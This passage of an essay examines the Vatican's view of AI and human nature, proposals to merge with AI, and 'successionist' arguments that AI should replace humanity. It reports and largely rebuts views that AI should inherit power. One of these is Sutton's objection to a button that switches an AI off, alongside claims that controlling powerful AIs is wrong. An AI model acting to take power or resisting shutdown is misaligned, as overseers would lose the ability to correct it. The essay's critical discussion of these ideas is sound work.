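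Posthumanists have a stronger complaint. In a footnote, the Vatican says that transhumanists and posthumanists both treat the body more as an obstacle than as part of who a person is. But posthumanism is also an academic school, and one of its best-known books argues nearly the opposite. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles criticised the idea that a mind is information that could leave its body behind. Her nightmare was a culture of posthumans who regard their bodies as fashion accessories, a concern the Vatican shares.

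Part of the trouble is that "posthumanist" has more than one meaning. The Vatican uses it for people who expect technology to change us until we are no longer truly human, which is close to Bostrom's sense of "posthuman". The International Theological Commission applies it mainly to theorists who question whether there is a fixed human form worth preserving. Leo XIV combines the two meanings, so his description fits few posthumanists exactly. The National Catholic Register, which is sympathetic to him, concedes that "transhumanist" and "posthumanist" are both vague labels that cover an array of movements.

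Christian transhumanists have been friendlier to the encyclical. Christian Transhumanism's *On the Magnificence of Humanity* commends the pope's pastoral approach and says that the encyclical makes readers ask what these technologies will do to "uplift the least among us". The Christian Transhumanist Association has long held that God's work includes the renewal of humanity, and that science and technology grow out of people's creation in God's image. The Vatican accepts much of this. It calls technological progress part of God's plan and describes human work as collaborating with God to perfect the visible creation. Christian transhumanists can fairly ask why the human body should be the one part of creation that people may repair but not improve.

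### Two secular versions

An argument that machines will never equal us need not involve the soul. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human-level AI is mathematically impossible. They say that human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system, and that nobody can build a mathematical model of such a system that would run on a computer.

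Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from merely complicated ones. The same few laws always govern the planets, so astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead, whereas a brain constantly takes in energy and information, changes as it does so, and responds differently to the same thing in different circumstances. Machine learning needs examples that resemble the cases the system will later handle. But any remark in a conversation can change the subject, the mood or the reason for talking, so Landgrebe and Smith think that no collection of past conversations could represent the next one.

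Conversation has turned out to be an awkward example for Landgrebe and Smith. In a 2019 paper, they argued that computers cannot pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In a 2025 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a program. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it had been instructed to play a particular character. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that five minutes is far too short, and a good judge with a whole afternoon would surely do better. Still, the experiment shows that a program can handle a good deal of open conversation without anyone having written down the mathematics of the brain.

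A model can also imitate a system without predicting exactly what it will do. Meteorologists cannot say whether it will rain on a given afternoon two months from now, but their models produce realistic rain. Similarly, an artificial brain would only need to act as sensibly as a particular brain, not do exactly what that brain would have done next.

The larger problem is that Landgrebe and Smith assume a machine could equal human intelligence only by modelling it. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go without a model of a human player. To rule out something similar for general ability, they would have to show that no other method could work. The complexity of the brain doesn't show this, because it bears only on the method of modelling human intelligence.

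The philosopher Shannon Vallor accepts that AI systems outperform people at many things, but in *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024) she objects to calling them "superhuman". Systems get that label by beating people at tasks, usually tasks that somebody would pay for, so the word suggests that being human amounts to performing such tasks. Present systems have no experience of the world and care about nothing, and she thinks that calling them more than human makes us forget how much experience and caring matter in us.

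The Vatican has almost the same worry, that comparing people closely with AI encourages us to value people for the work they can do. It answers that human dignity does not depend on ability, so an unconscious patient who can do nothing still has all of it.

Vallor seems right about the risk. If the manager of a care home reads that a machine is a superhuman carer, he may cut staff, and the residents may get their pills on time from a machine that does not mind whether they live. But in their definitions, Good and Bostrom claim only that a machine could outperform people, and one can use those definitions without thinking that a carer is nothing more than her tasks. Avoiding the word "superhuman" is also risky, because a government that rejected it as demeaning to people might fail to notice how capable the machines had become.

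### Turing's elephant and the functionalist reply

Alan Turing answered the theological objection to thinking machines in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed the Turing test. As he stated it, the objection is that thinking is a function of the immortal soul, which God has given to every man and woman but to no animal or machine. Turing replied that this limits God's power. If God saw fit, he could surely give a soul to an elephant, though presumably only to one with a brain good enough to use it, and he could do the same for a machine. Engineers who built such a machine would be usurping God's power no more than parents do, Turing argued, since both would merely be "providing mansions for the souls that He creates".

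Turing's reply is a good one to anyone who says that a thinking machine is impossible because souls come from God. On the Catholic view, children's souls also come from God, and nobody concludes that children can't think. However, a theologian can answer that God's power to give a machine a soul doesn't show that he does so. In the Vatican's account, body and soul form a single nature, so a human soul is not a separate thing that could occupy any sufficiently advanced machine. Turing's reply leaves a thinking machine possible, but it gives no reason to expect one with a soul and no way to recognise one.

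The Vatican objects that the Turing test covers only specific intellectual tasks and leaves out emotion, creativity and the moral and religious sense. This is partly unfair, since the judge may ask about anything, and Turing imagined a judge questioning the machine about a sonnet. But the Vatican is right that the test ignores how the machine produces its answers.

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes its owner wince, complain and want it to stop. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it is made of cells or silicon. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who developed functionalism in the 1960s, later remarked that we could be made of Swiss cheese and it wouldn't matter. How a machine produces its answers may still matter to a functionalist, but its material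 does not.

Functionalists often defend their view with a story about gradual replacement, and Chalmers has used one. Surgeons replace one of a woman's brain cells with a chip that responds to every signal exactly as the cell did. She notices no change, and they replace the rest one by one while she talks about her headache just as she would have without the surgery. If she feels nothing by the end, either her feelings vanished with one particular cell, which seems arbitrary, or they faded while she went on sincerely describing them.

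John Searle thought that functionalists confuse imitating a process with having it. A simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason why a simulated mind should feel anything. Functionalists reply that simulating some processes does reproduce them, since a simulated calculator really adds. Neither side has settled whether feeling is more like rain or more like addition.

Functionalism is therefore a serious reason to doubt that machines can never have anything like a human nature, but not a reason to think that current ones do. A chatbot that writes "that sounds painful" may have no state that plays the role of sympathy, and a functionalist would want to examine its internal workings before deciding.

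The Vatican uses the word "functionalist" both for this theory of mind and for the habit of valuing people by their work, but a person can hold the theory without valuing people that way. Someone who thinks pain is a matter of how a system is organised may still think an unconscious patient matters as much as anyone else.

### Why the denial does not make machines safe

If the Church is right that no machine will ever have a human nature, someone might conclude that machines will never surpass us and so can never threaten us. Landgrebe and Smith come close to this conclusion when they argue that machines cannot equal human intelligence and therefore will never rule the world.

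The first step changes the meaning of "surpass". A machine without a human nature cannot surpass us in sympathy or conscience, but it can surpass us in chemistry. The second step would fail even if machines remained behind us in everything that matters. The malaria parasite has no conscience and cannot reason, yet it kills more than half a million people a year. To be dangerous, a machine needs enough capability to cause the harm in question and some way to reach its victims. It does not need to understand what it is doing, in the full human sense or any other.

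Lacking a human nature can make a machine more dangerous. A soldier ordered to fire on a crowd may refuse because he cannot bring himself to do it, but an autonomous weapon will fire unless someone has designed it not to. The Vatican itself calls such weapons a grave concern because they lack the human capacity for moral judgment, and it repeats Francis's demand that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. It would have no reason to demand this if it believed that machines without a conscience were harmless.

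Leo XIV writes that technology is not in itself hostile to humanity and has greatly improved people's lives, but he worries about who controls it. States used to direct most innovation, he says, but the main drivers are now private companies, often transnational, with more resources than many governments. He repeats Francis's warning that technological knowledge gives those who have it, and the money to use it, "an impressive dominance over the whole of humanity".

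Leo XIV illustrates the choice with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, the people build a tower to make a name for themselves, with one language and a single plan, and end up scattered. In Jerusalem, Nehemiah surveys the ruined walls, calls the families together and gives each a section to rebuild. The building material is harmless in both stories, and the outcome depends on the builders. He wants AI to be built more like the walls.

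That comparison works less well for systems that learn. The Vatican takes seriously the fear that AI could threaten humanity's survival, but considers misuse by malicious people a more pressing danger. It also says that AI systems ultimately pursue goals people have given them, but admits that people may have less control over these systems as the systems get better at learning independently. A system could then do harm that none of its makers intended. The Vatican would still hold the makers responsible, and rightly, but they might be unable to stop it.

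## Kurzweil's proposal to merge with AI, and the fear of enhanced people

People may be unable to stop a system they have built, and one transhumanist answer is that they should become part of it. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of this merger, expects people to connect their brains to AI until brain and machine work as one mind. EDRM's *Ray Kurzweil’s New Book* (2024) quotes him as saying that computers "aren't in competition with us", because they are an extension of us. If he is right, superhuman machines need not threaten people, because the superhuman minds will be our own.

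### Kurzweil's timetable

Kurzweil set out the steps in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and kept the main dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). In Penguin's summary of the later book, AI overtakes people by the end of this decade and far surpasses them during the 2030s. According to NAB Amplify, Kurzweil said in a TED talk that nanobots (microscopic robots) would connect our brains to the cloud in the 2030s, and that this would expand our intelligence a millionfold by 2045. He calls this expansion the Singularity. Elsewhere he has said a billionfold, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025).

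The date of 2045 comes from a calculation about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs. Kurzweil expected a thousand dollars to buy about $10^{17}$ calculations per second in the early 2030s. If the world then spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines can perform

$$\frac{10^{12}}{10^{3}} \times 10^{17} = 10^{26}$$

calculations per second. Kurzweil put one human brain at $10^{16}$, so this equals ten billion brains. By the mid-2040s, he thought, a year's new machines would be a billion times more powerful than all human brains together, and he took that to be enough to transform human life. AI Impacts describe this last step as a guess, and it is hard to see what else it could be, since the calculation counts operations without specifying what the machines do with them.

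Some of the forecasts from 2005 are now due.

| Forecast | Date | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand dollars buys the computing power of a brain | about 2020 | Missed, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Software models of human intelligence work well | mid-2020s | Due, and arguable |
| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Not yet due |
| Nanobots connect brains to the cloud | 2030s | Not yet due |
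| Merger multiplies human intelligence | 2045 | Not yet due |

In 2020 a graphics card at that price was a few hundred times too slow to reach $10^{16}$ calculations per second in ordinary arithmetic. Whether the forecast for the mid-2020s was right depends on what counts as a model of human intelligence. Language models do much of what intelligent people do, but Kurzweil expected the software to come largely from reverse-engineering the brain, and nobody has done that.

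Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is holding up better. GPT-4.5 has already passed a five-minute version of the Turing test, although Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor requires two-hour interviews. In 2024, he told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change the date, but that the forecast would probably come true sooner. He also kept his forecast for 2045.

Kurzweil's predictions are hard to score. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that in 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86%, and that some independent estimates were much lower. Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia* objects that he treats progress as a straight line when the history of technology is full of dead ends. So far his predictions about machines have been more accurate than those about merging with them. Surgeons have implanted electrodes that let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking, which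 greatly helps the patients but does not make them more intelligent.

The order of the steps matters more than the exact years. Kurzweil expects AI to surpass people around 2029 and the merger to be complete in 2045, so for perhaps fifteen years superhuman machines would exist alongside people who have not fully merged with them. He also expects the machines to help build the connection. Publishers Weekly's *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes him as writing that people will engineer the interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". Merging therefore can't protect us from the first superhuman machines, because they would already have to be safe and helpful for anyone to get as far as merging.

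### Altman and the conflict of species

In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman argues for merging with AI as a safety measure and calls it "probably our best-case scenario". He argues that two species will come into conflict if both want something only one can have, and that humans and AI both want to be the dominant species. He therefore thinks we should want a single team whose members all care about one another. Otherwise, he thinks, we may be the "biological bootloader for digital intelligence". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Some writers, such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, have welcomed that outcome, but Altman does not.

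Altman assumes that a superhuman AI would want to dominate, but the definition of superintelligence doesn't imply this. There are arguments that a machine with quite different goals would seek power anyway, but he doesn't give one. His safe outcome also depends on the team members caring about each other. If AI cares about people, the two can live together as separate beings, as people and dogs do. Connecting an AI that doesn't care about people to someone's brain doesn't seem like a sensible precaution.

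Altman says the merge could take many forms, including electrodes in our brains or everyone becoming really close friends with a chatbot. The second is hardly a merger, since friends remain separate parties who can quarrel. He also thinks the merge has already begun, because phones direct what we do and social media feeds determine how we feel, and he admits that he became extremely addicted to the internet himself. If this is an early stage of merging, it gives little reason to want the later ones, because software that no single person understands is steering people towards whatever its makers chose to optimise.

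Within days after Altman's essay appeared on his blog, Hudson (2017) replied in *We're not in the merge* that the essay assumes the machines will want to bring us with them. This objection is right about Kurzweil's later steps but less clearly right about the early ones, because a near-future brain implant would have no wishes and would do what its engineers built it to do.

Altman has not dropped the idea of merging with AI. TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon* quotes him writing in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly". A blog post, *The Merge is a Business Plan* (2026), reports that OpenAI led an investment in Merge Labs, his brain-computer interface company, in January 2026. In May 2026 he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to augment people, not entities to replace them. The Nation (2026) contrasts this with the 2017 essay. The two statements can be consistent if the tools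 remain tools after people connect themselves to them.

### A mind that is 0.1% biological

Suppose a woman adds to her brain an artificial part with exactly the same capacity. Her brain stays as it is, while engineers double the capacity of the artificial part $n$ times. The biological share of the whole is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2^{n}}$$

The brain's share of the whole starts at one half and falls to 1/1025, or just under 0.1%, after ten doublings. Kurzweil's millionfold increase takes about twenty doublings and leaves the brain with a millionth of the whole.

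The biological part of the woman's mind could stay in control even if it supplied only a small share of her capacity, just as a small rudder steers a large ship. She might use the artificial part much as she now uses a calculator, turning to it when she needs something, and then she would be in charge however large it grew.

But Kurzweil expects the artificial part to think with her. Suppose she is wondering whether to leave her job. The artificial part compares thousands of ways her life might go, and she becomes convinced that she should resign. The decision feels like her own because the conviction comes to her as her convictions always have. She can't check the reasoning because there is far more of it than her brain could follow. Whether she is still in control depends on whether the artificial part works toward what she wants, which is the alignment problem again. Hyperdimensional's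 *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that people may need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. Fusion would do that only if somebody had solved alignment first, and a failure would be harder to notice than in a separate machine because she would experience the machine's errors as her own opinions.

An advocate of merger can reply that brains already contain a similar arrangement. The human cortex is much larger than the older structures that make us hungry, yet much of what it does is help us get food. This shows that a large, clever part can serve a small, simple one. However, the cortex and the older structures evolved together over millions of years, and animals in which they worked badly together tended to die. A company would design the artificial part in a few years and update it every few months.

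### Copies and gradual replacement

A person who merges with AI might survive but lose control, like a passenger, or the merger might kill her and leave something else in her place. Nautilus asks who you would be if part of your identity were in the cloud and someone could restore it to a new body after a fatal accident.

Susan Schneider thinks the restored person would be someone else. In *Artificial You* (2019), she examines the view that a person is a pattern of information and that copying the pattern would therefore preserve the person. If a clinic scanned a man's brain without harming him and ran the copy on a computer, the copy would remember his wedding and believe it was him. But he would still be sitting in the clinic, and one man cannot be two separate individuals, so having his pattern is not enough to make the copy him. Destroying his brain during the scan would not change this,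 because his death can't turn the copy into him, so the procedure would not save a dying man even if the copy were an excellent replacement.

Schneider's objection is strongest against uploading and backups. Kurzweil mostly expects more gradual change, and for that Chalmers has a better argument. Chalmers asks whether the person, as well as their feelings, would survive the replacement of brain cells with chips. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly what the old cells did. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, since his memories and conversation are unchanged after each operation. If he survives each month, he survives all hundred, and by then nothing biological is left in his brain.

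One objection is that small steps can add up to a large difference, as when a man goes bald by losing one hair at a time. Perhaps survival also comes in degrees, and a person whose brain is gradually replaced is a little less himself each month. Chalmers is aware of this possibility and does not claim certainty about uploading in general, but he considers gradual replacement the safest way to do it. I think most people would agree with him about at least the first few months, since some patients already have artificial parts in their brains and their families do not think they have died.

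The argument covers less of Kurzweil's proposal than it seems to, because it depends on each new part doing what the old part did, and the point of merging is to add parts that do things no brain has done. The woman's brain may be intact after ten doublings, but she now has a thousand times as much thought going on outside it. People do survive enormous mental growth, since a professor of sixty is the same person as the child who could not tie her shoes. But the professor may care about almost nothing the child cared about. The woman could likewise survive the merger but become a being that remembers her family and no longer finds them interesting. Chalmers himself doubts that a biological core could keep up with the rest for long, and he thinks people who want to match the speed of nonbiological systems will probably have to give it up entirely.

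### The people who do not merge

Schneider and Chalmers are concerned with what happens to the enhanced person. But even if the merger works for everyone who chooses it, people who refuse it or can't afford it also have reason to worry.

The lawyers George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi describe the worst case in *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002), an article about human cloning and inheritable genetic changes. They argue that cloning will lead to attempts to make "better" children and that, if these succeed, a new species or subspecies will emerge. These posthumans will probably regard ordinary people as inferior, even as savages, and "fit for slavery or slaughter". Ordinary people may see the posthumans as a threat and kill them first. Annas and colleagues conclude that this predictable potential for genocide makes species-altering experiments potential weapons of mass destruction.

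Annas and colleagues proposed an international treaty, the Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species. Its first article would require states to stop anyone from starting a pregnancy with embryos or reproductive cells that carry intentional inheritable changes, and its second would do the same for cloning. States could not join with reservations. Annas and colleagues also wanted both acts to become international crimes. They appealed to the precautionary principle, which requires those who propose a dangerous activity to show that it is likely to do more good than harm, and they thought that only a body representing everyone on Earth could decide to alter the species. They considered the physical dangers to the children reason enough for a ban, so their case for the treaty does not depend entirely on the prediction of genocide.

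No such treaty exists. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. The experiment would have been a crime under the first article of the proposed treaty, and scientists widely condemned it, but possible resistance to a virus does not make the twins a master species.

The treaty would not have covered Kurzweil's plan either, because brain implants are not inheritable and a couple who had merged with AI would still have ordinary babies. This weakens the comparison with separate species, since anyone could in principle merge later. The danger remains, though, because people have enslaved one another over differences much smaller than a millionfold gap in intelligence.

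Bostrom (2005) replied to Annas and colleagues in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity*. He argues that every society runs the risk that one group will decide to enslave or kill another, and that laws and institutions exist to prevent this and do so even though citizens differ greatly in strength and intelligence. He also doubts that there would be two distinct species, and expects a continuum of people with different enhancements, overlapping with those who have none. He points out that the tallest 90% of the population do not gang up to kill or enslave the shortest 10%, although they already could.

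The example of tall people is a good argument against the idea that any superior group will attack, but a weaker one against the fear of a vastly superior group. Tall people have no common cause, and the police can arrest any of them. Laws restrain the strong partly because enough other people, acting together, are stronger. If a few people who had merged with AI could outwit every police force and army, they would obey the law only as long as they wanted to.

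Bostrom considers the case of a being so radically enhanced that it, or a small group like it, could take over the planet. He says its creator would be obliged to ensure that it had humane inclinations and no psychopathic tendencies. In 2005 he regarded this case as science fiction and thought it should be kept separate from gradual improvements in health and ability. However, people who merged with AI as Kurzweil proposes would belong in this category, and Bostrom did not intend his reassurance about tall people to cover them.

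### Equal status and Agar's worry

Bostrom also argues that posthumans could gain dignity without ordinary people losing any. Western societies have extended full moral status to women, men without property and people who are not white, and nobody else lost status as a result. He thinks societies could include posthumans in the same way.

In *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), the philosopher Allen Buchanan argued that personhood depends on passing a threshold. On the view he prefers, anyone who can reason about what to do, and can answer to others for it, is a person, and all persons have equal moral status. A judge may reason better than most of the people she sentences, but she does not matter more than they do. Likewise, a posthuman who reasoned far better than any judge would be an enhanced person, not a higher kind of being.

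In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Nicholas Agar (2012) accepts that the differences among people today don't affect their moral status, but argues that there could be a higher threshold. Similarly, a language school may put students of quite different ability in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. He argues that we already recognise three levels: rocks, which have no moral status; sentient animals such as sheep, which have some; and persons. Since reasoning could improve without limit, he thinks there is probably a further level. Our inability to describe what would qualify someone for it doesn't show that it can't exist, since a sheep couldn't describe what qualifies us for ours.

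Agar calls beings at this level post-persons, and he assumes that they would treat us exactly as we deserved. Even so, they might be justified in experimenting on us, for the same reason that people think it acceptable to experiment on monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. We would make excellent subjects because they would be descended from us. He also cites Kurzweil's prediction that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all matter into a medium for thought, which could include the matter in ordinary people's bodies. He concludes that it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons, because we have no duty to create them and would have to give their needs priority once they existed.

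Three levels are not many to generalise from, and they differ in kind, since sheep can suffer, unlike rocks, and people can be held responsible, unlike sheep. Agar does not identify anything comparable that post-persons would have and we would lack, though on his theory we shouldn't expect him to. His analogy with animals might also lead a reader who finds it monstrous that post-persons could experiment on us to conclude that we should stop experimenting on monkeys. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, is sympathetic to the idea that post-persons are possible, but replies that creating them need not be wrong, because ordinary people might get enough in return, such as cures for their own diseases. Agar had anticipated this reply, noting that monkeys used in Parkinson's research do not get the treatments.

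If Buchanan is right, enhanced people who enslaved us would be doing something wrong, but that would not stop them. Slave owners in the American South were wrong about the moral status of the people they owned, even though some had read in the Declaration of Independence that all men are created equal. Annas and colleagues are predicting how enhanced people would behave, and no theory of moral status can refute that prediction.

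Those who fear enhanced people predict thoroughly human behaviour. The posthumans feel contempt for people who are less able, and the ordinary people strike first because they are afraid. Even Agar's well-behaved post-persons do to us what we do to monkeys, for much the same reasons. All of this has precedents in history, and none of it requires a machine with strange goals of its own. A man who resents his neighbour can now do little more than complain. After a merger of the kind Kurzweil expects, he would still have his memories, feelings and sense of grievance, but he might be able to ruin his neighbour, or the whole town, before anyone noticed.

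If the merger preserved their characters, merged people would also keep human sympathy and conscience, and many would be kind to the rest of us. But ordinary people would depend on that kindness, and a single merged person who lacked it might be enough to cause a disaster.

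## The "worthy successor" proposal: AI as humanity's replacement

People who want to merge with AI hope to survive being surpassed. Other writers think that humanity could die out and still count as a success if it left something better behind. Their view is now called successionism, because they want AI to succeed humanity as its heir.

Some people want humans to hand over power to AI but go on living. A writer for Forethought argues that humans should hand over difficult decisions to AIs capable of philosophical reflection, because such AIs would be less likely than people to make horrendous moral errors. The writer answers the worry that this would disenfranchise humans by arguing that not handing over these decisions would disenfranchise far more beings, and more seriously. A world governed by machines could still be full of people, whereas successionists in the full sense would accept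 human extinction.

### Moravec's mind children

The best-known image of this view comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who described intelligent robots as our descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years. People inherit both genes and culture, and until now culture has needed living people to carry it. Moravec argued that once machines can build and improve other machines without our help, culture will pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human genes will no longer be needed.

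Moravec predicted that these machines would displace the human race, although individuals might join them by moving their minds into machines. This did not alarm him much. In a later book, *Robot* (1999), he recommended giving the machines every advantage and bowing out when people could no longer contribute. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, asked in a 1994 article whether robots would inherit the earth, and answered that they would, but as our children.

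Comparing AI to children makes displacement sound ordinary, since every generation gives way to the next. But parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and most hope their children will outlive them, not displace them while they are still alive.

Google co-founder Larry Page took Moravec's side at a birthday party for Elon Musk in 2015. Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully* repeats the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection that Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of being a "speciesist". The published accounts come from Musk and his friends, so they may be unfair to Page.

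Speciesism originally meant discounting an animal's suffering because the animal belongs to another species. Someone who opposes it thinks a pig's pain counts as much as similar pain in a person, but need not think pigs should replace people. If digital minds can suffer, Musk would be wrong to ignore their suffering, but he could take it seriously and still not want them to replace us.

### Sutton's argument, and where prediction becomes approval

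Richard Sutton, who wants AI to learn from experience instead of from human data, thinks that succession will happen whether or not people want it. He explained why to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
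4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to people augmented by AI. The second possibility makes this conclusion much milder than it sounds, because humanity would have changed in the way Kurzweil hopes and would not necessarily have died out.

He needs the first step because a single world authority could forbid the research. But countries have sometimes cooperated on bans without one, as when they agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer and largely did so. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to keep, since a country that cheated might gain an enormous advantage. The next two steps resemble Chalmers's argument but omit his qualification that a war, a ban or a lack of interest might interrupt the process.

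The fourth step is the least secure. Intelligence and power are only loosely related among people, and few heads of government are the cleverest people in their countries. Sutton could reply that the differences in intelligence between people are small, and that a larger difference matters more. Gorillas are much stronger than we are, yet their survival depends on what people decide to do with the forests. This is a good reply, but people gained that power partly because they wanted the timber. A machine far more intelligent than we are will gain power only if it seeks power or people hand it over, and Sutton does not show that either will happen.

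Patel accepts all four steps, but is less cheerful about them. Sutton admits that succession could turn out well or badly and says he is just trying to be realistic. He then moves from prediction to advocacy, encouraging people to think positively about it for two reasons. First, people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would mean they had succeeded. Second, it would begin a new stage of the universe. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and now life is giving rise to designed beings. Humans, animals and plants can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand what they make and improve it. Sutton thinks we should be proud of our part in this.

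The four steps don't support either reason. Everybody will die, but this doesn't make death good. The gap between being inevitable and being good is easy to miss in *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk Sutton gave in February 2026 (Sutton, 2026). He suggests seeing AI as an inevitable stage in the history of the universe, and concludes directly from this that people should embrace it. He recommends doing so with courage and pride, but people also need courage when something terrible is inevitable.

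Today's AI is also a poor example of design by people who understand what they are making. Engineers design the training process, but nobody fully understands how the resulting network works. In this respect the engineers are more like parents than like the designers Sutton describes.

Sutton thinks we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified by them. Patel answers that kinship is not enough reason to hand over power. The Nazis were human, and anyone who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to put them in charge. Sutton says the world is in pretty bad shape, which makes him open to change. Patel replies that the Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and that a Russian who was tired of the tsar would have been wise to ask which kind of change was coming.

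In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Sutton asks whether parents would want a button that turned their child off for doing the wrong thing. They wouldn't, but they spend years teaching the child not to hurt people, and if the child grows up to be a murderer, other people lock him up. Patel suggests raising AIs in much the same way, with values such as honesty and a willingness to refuse harmful requests. Sutton doubts that there are values everyone can agree on, though he accepts that we try to teach our children general principles.

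Sutton also says that change should be voluntary. This condition is humane, but it is hard to reconcile with his prediction that succession is inevitable, because inevitable succession will also happen to people who would refuse it. They can choose how to feel about it, as Sutton says, but accepting something they cannot prevent does not make it voluntary.

Sutton has a peaceful succession in mind. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued at a 2023 conference in Toronto that some AIs might deserve citizenship, that keeping powerful ones as slaves would be wrong, and that AIs and people with different goals could live together peacefully. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google supported him, saying that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. That may be true of deliberate extermination, but people have wiped out the dodo, the great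 auk and many other animals, mostly without intending to.

### Faggella and the New York symposium

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has done the most to turn succession into a programme. Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining a worthy successor as having "more capability, intelligence, ability to survive and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". Faggella also wants the successor to be conscious, to keep developing powers and kinds of value that people cannot imagine, and to be so impressive that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place.

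Faggella expects humanity to fade out not long after machines reach general intelligence. He doubts that we will have much control over this, but thinks we could try to arrange "a nice way of bowing out". Many possible successors would fail his standard of worthiness. He would regard an AI that destroyed us and then sat idle, for example, as a disaster.

He also interviews researchers and philosophers about which posthuman intelligences deserve to steer the future. His guests have included Sutton, in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, and Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularised the word "speciesism", in *Optimizing the Future for Joy, and the Exploration of the Good*. His guests do not necessarily agree with him.

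In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the worthy successor at the New York Academy of Sciences. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended on condition that she name only the keynote speakers, and described the event in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. Faggella told them that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it at present, and said there may be a better torch. He contrasted this "cosmic" way of thinking with one that ties our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes", and the audience applauded loudly.

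Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the same audience that he wanted AI to be a tool that helps people flourish. Faggella called Carson brave and said he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

The participants also disagreed among themselves. Some were transhumanists who hoped to keep a version of humanity going, and not all of them called themselves successionists. A biologist told Samuel that AI should work out how to merge with people and then control both its own evolution and ours. He expected only a select group of people to survive. A researcher from a major AI company thought it would be all right if nobody did. He reasoned that the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have trained on human text.

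His argument would apply equally well to a library. If a plague killed everyone but left the books intact, a good deal of what people had thought and felt would survive, but nobody would say that humanity had fared well. An AI could use what is in the books, which a library can't do. Whether that is any consolation depends on what the AI does with them and whether it is conscious.

Samuel regards successionism as highly influential. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, quoted in Futurism, thinks that few people believe in it but that they hold very influential positions. Believers are hard to count, partly because effective accelerationism, or e/acc, attracts people with different aims. The physicist Guillaume Verdon started the movement in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. He calls it a "meta-religion" of faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, with "no particular allegiance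 to the biological substrate". Vox reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has listed e/acc thinkers among his patron saints, and that Garry Tan, head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. But many people use the label simply because they oppose regulation and want new technology sooner, and they may never have thought about whether humans should continue to exist.

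Verdon's faith, like Sutton's pride, also wrongly treats a tendency in the universe as a reason to help it along. As far as physicists can tell, the universe is also drifting towards a cold, uniform state in which nothing happens, but nobody feels obliged to speed this up.

### Replacement as a duty and as insurance

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for replacement without appealing to cosmic evolution. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), he starts from a principle that many people would accept: if we can give future generations a much better world at a comparatively small sacrifice to ourselves, we have a strong moral reason to do it. He supposes that we will be able to create artificial beings with whatever physical and psychological traits we choose. We could make them happier, kinder and healthier than people. Since the planet's resources are limited, leaving them to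 human descendants would take them away from these beings, whose lives would be better. Shiller concludes that we should engineer our own extinction so that the artificial beings can have the resources.

AI could replace humanity with little harm to us only if nobody were killed, so the obvious method would be for people to stop having children. That would avoid the most serious objection, because a child who is never conceived cannot have a complaint.

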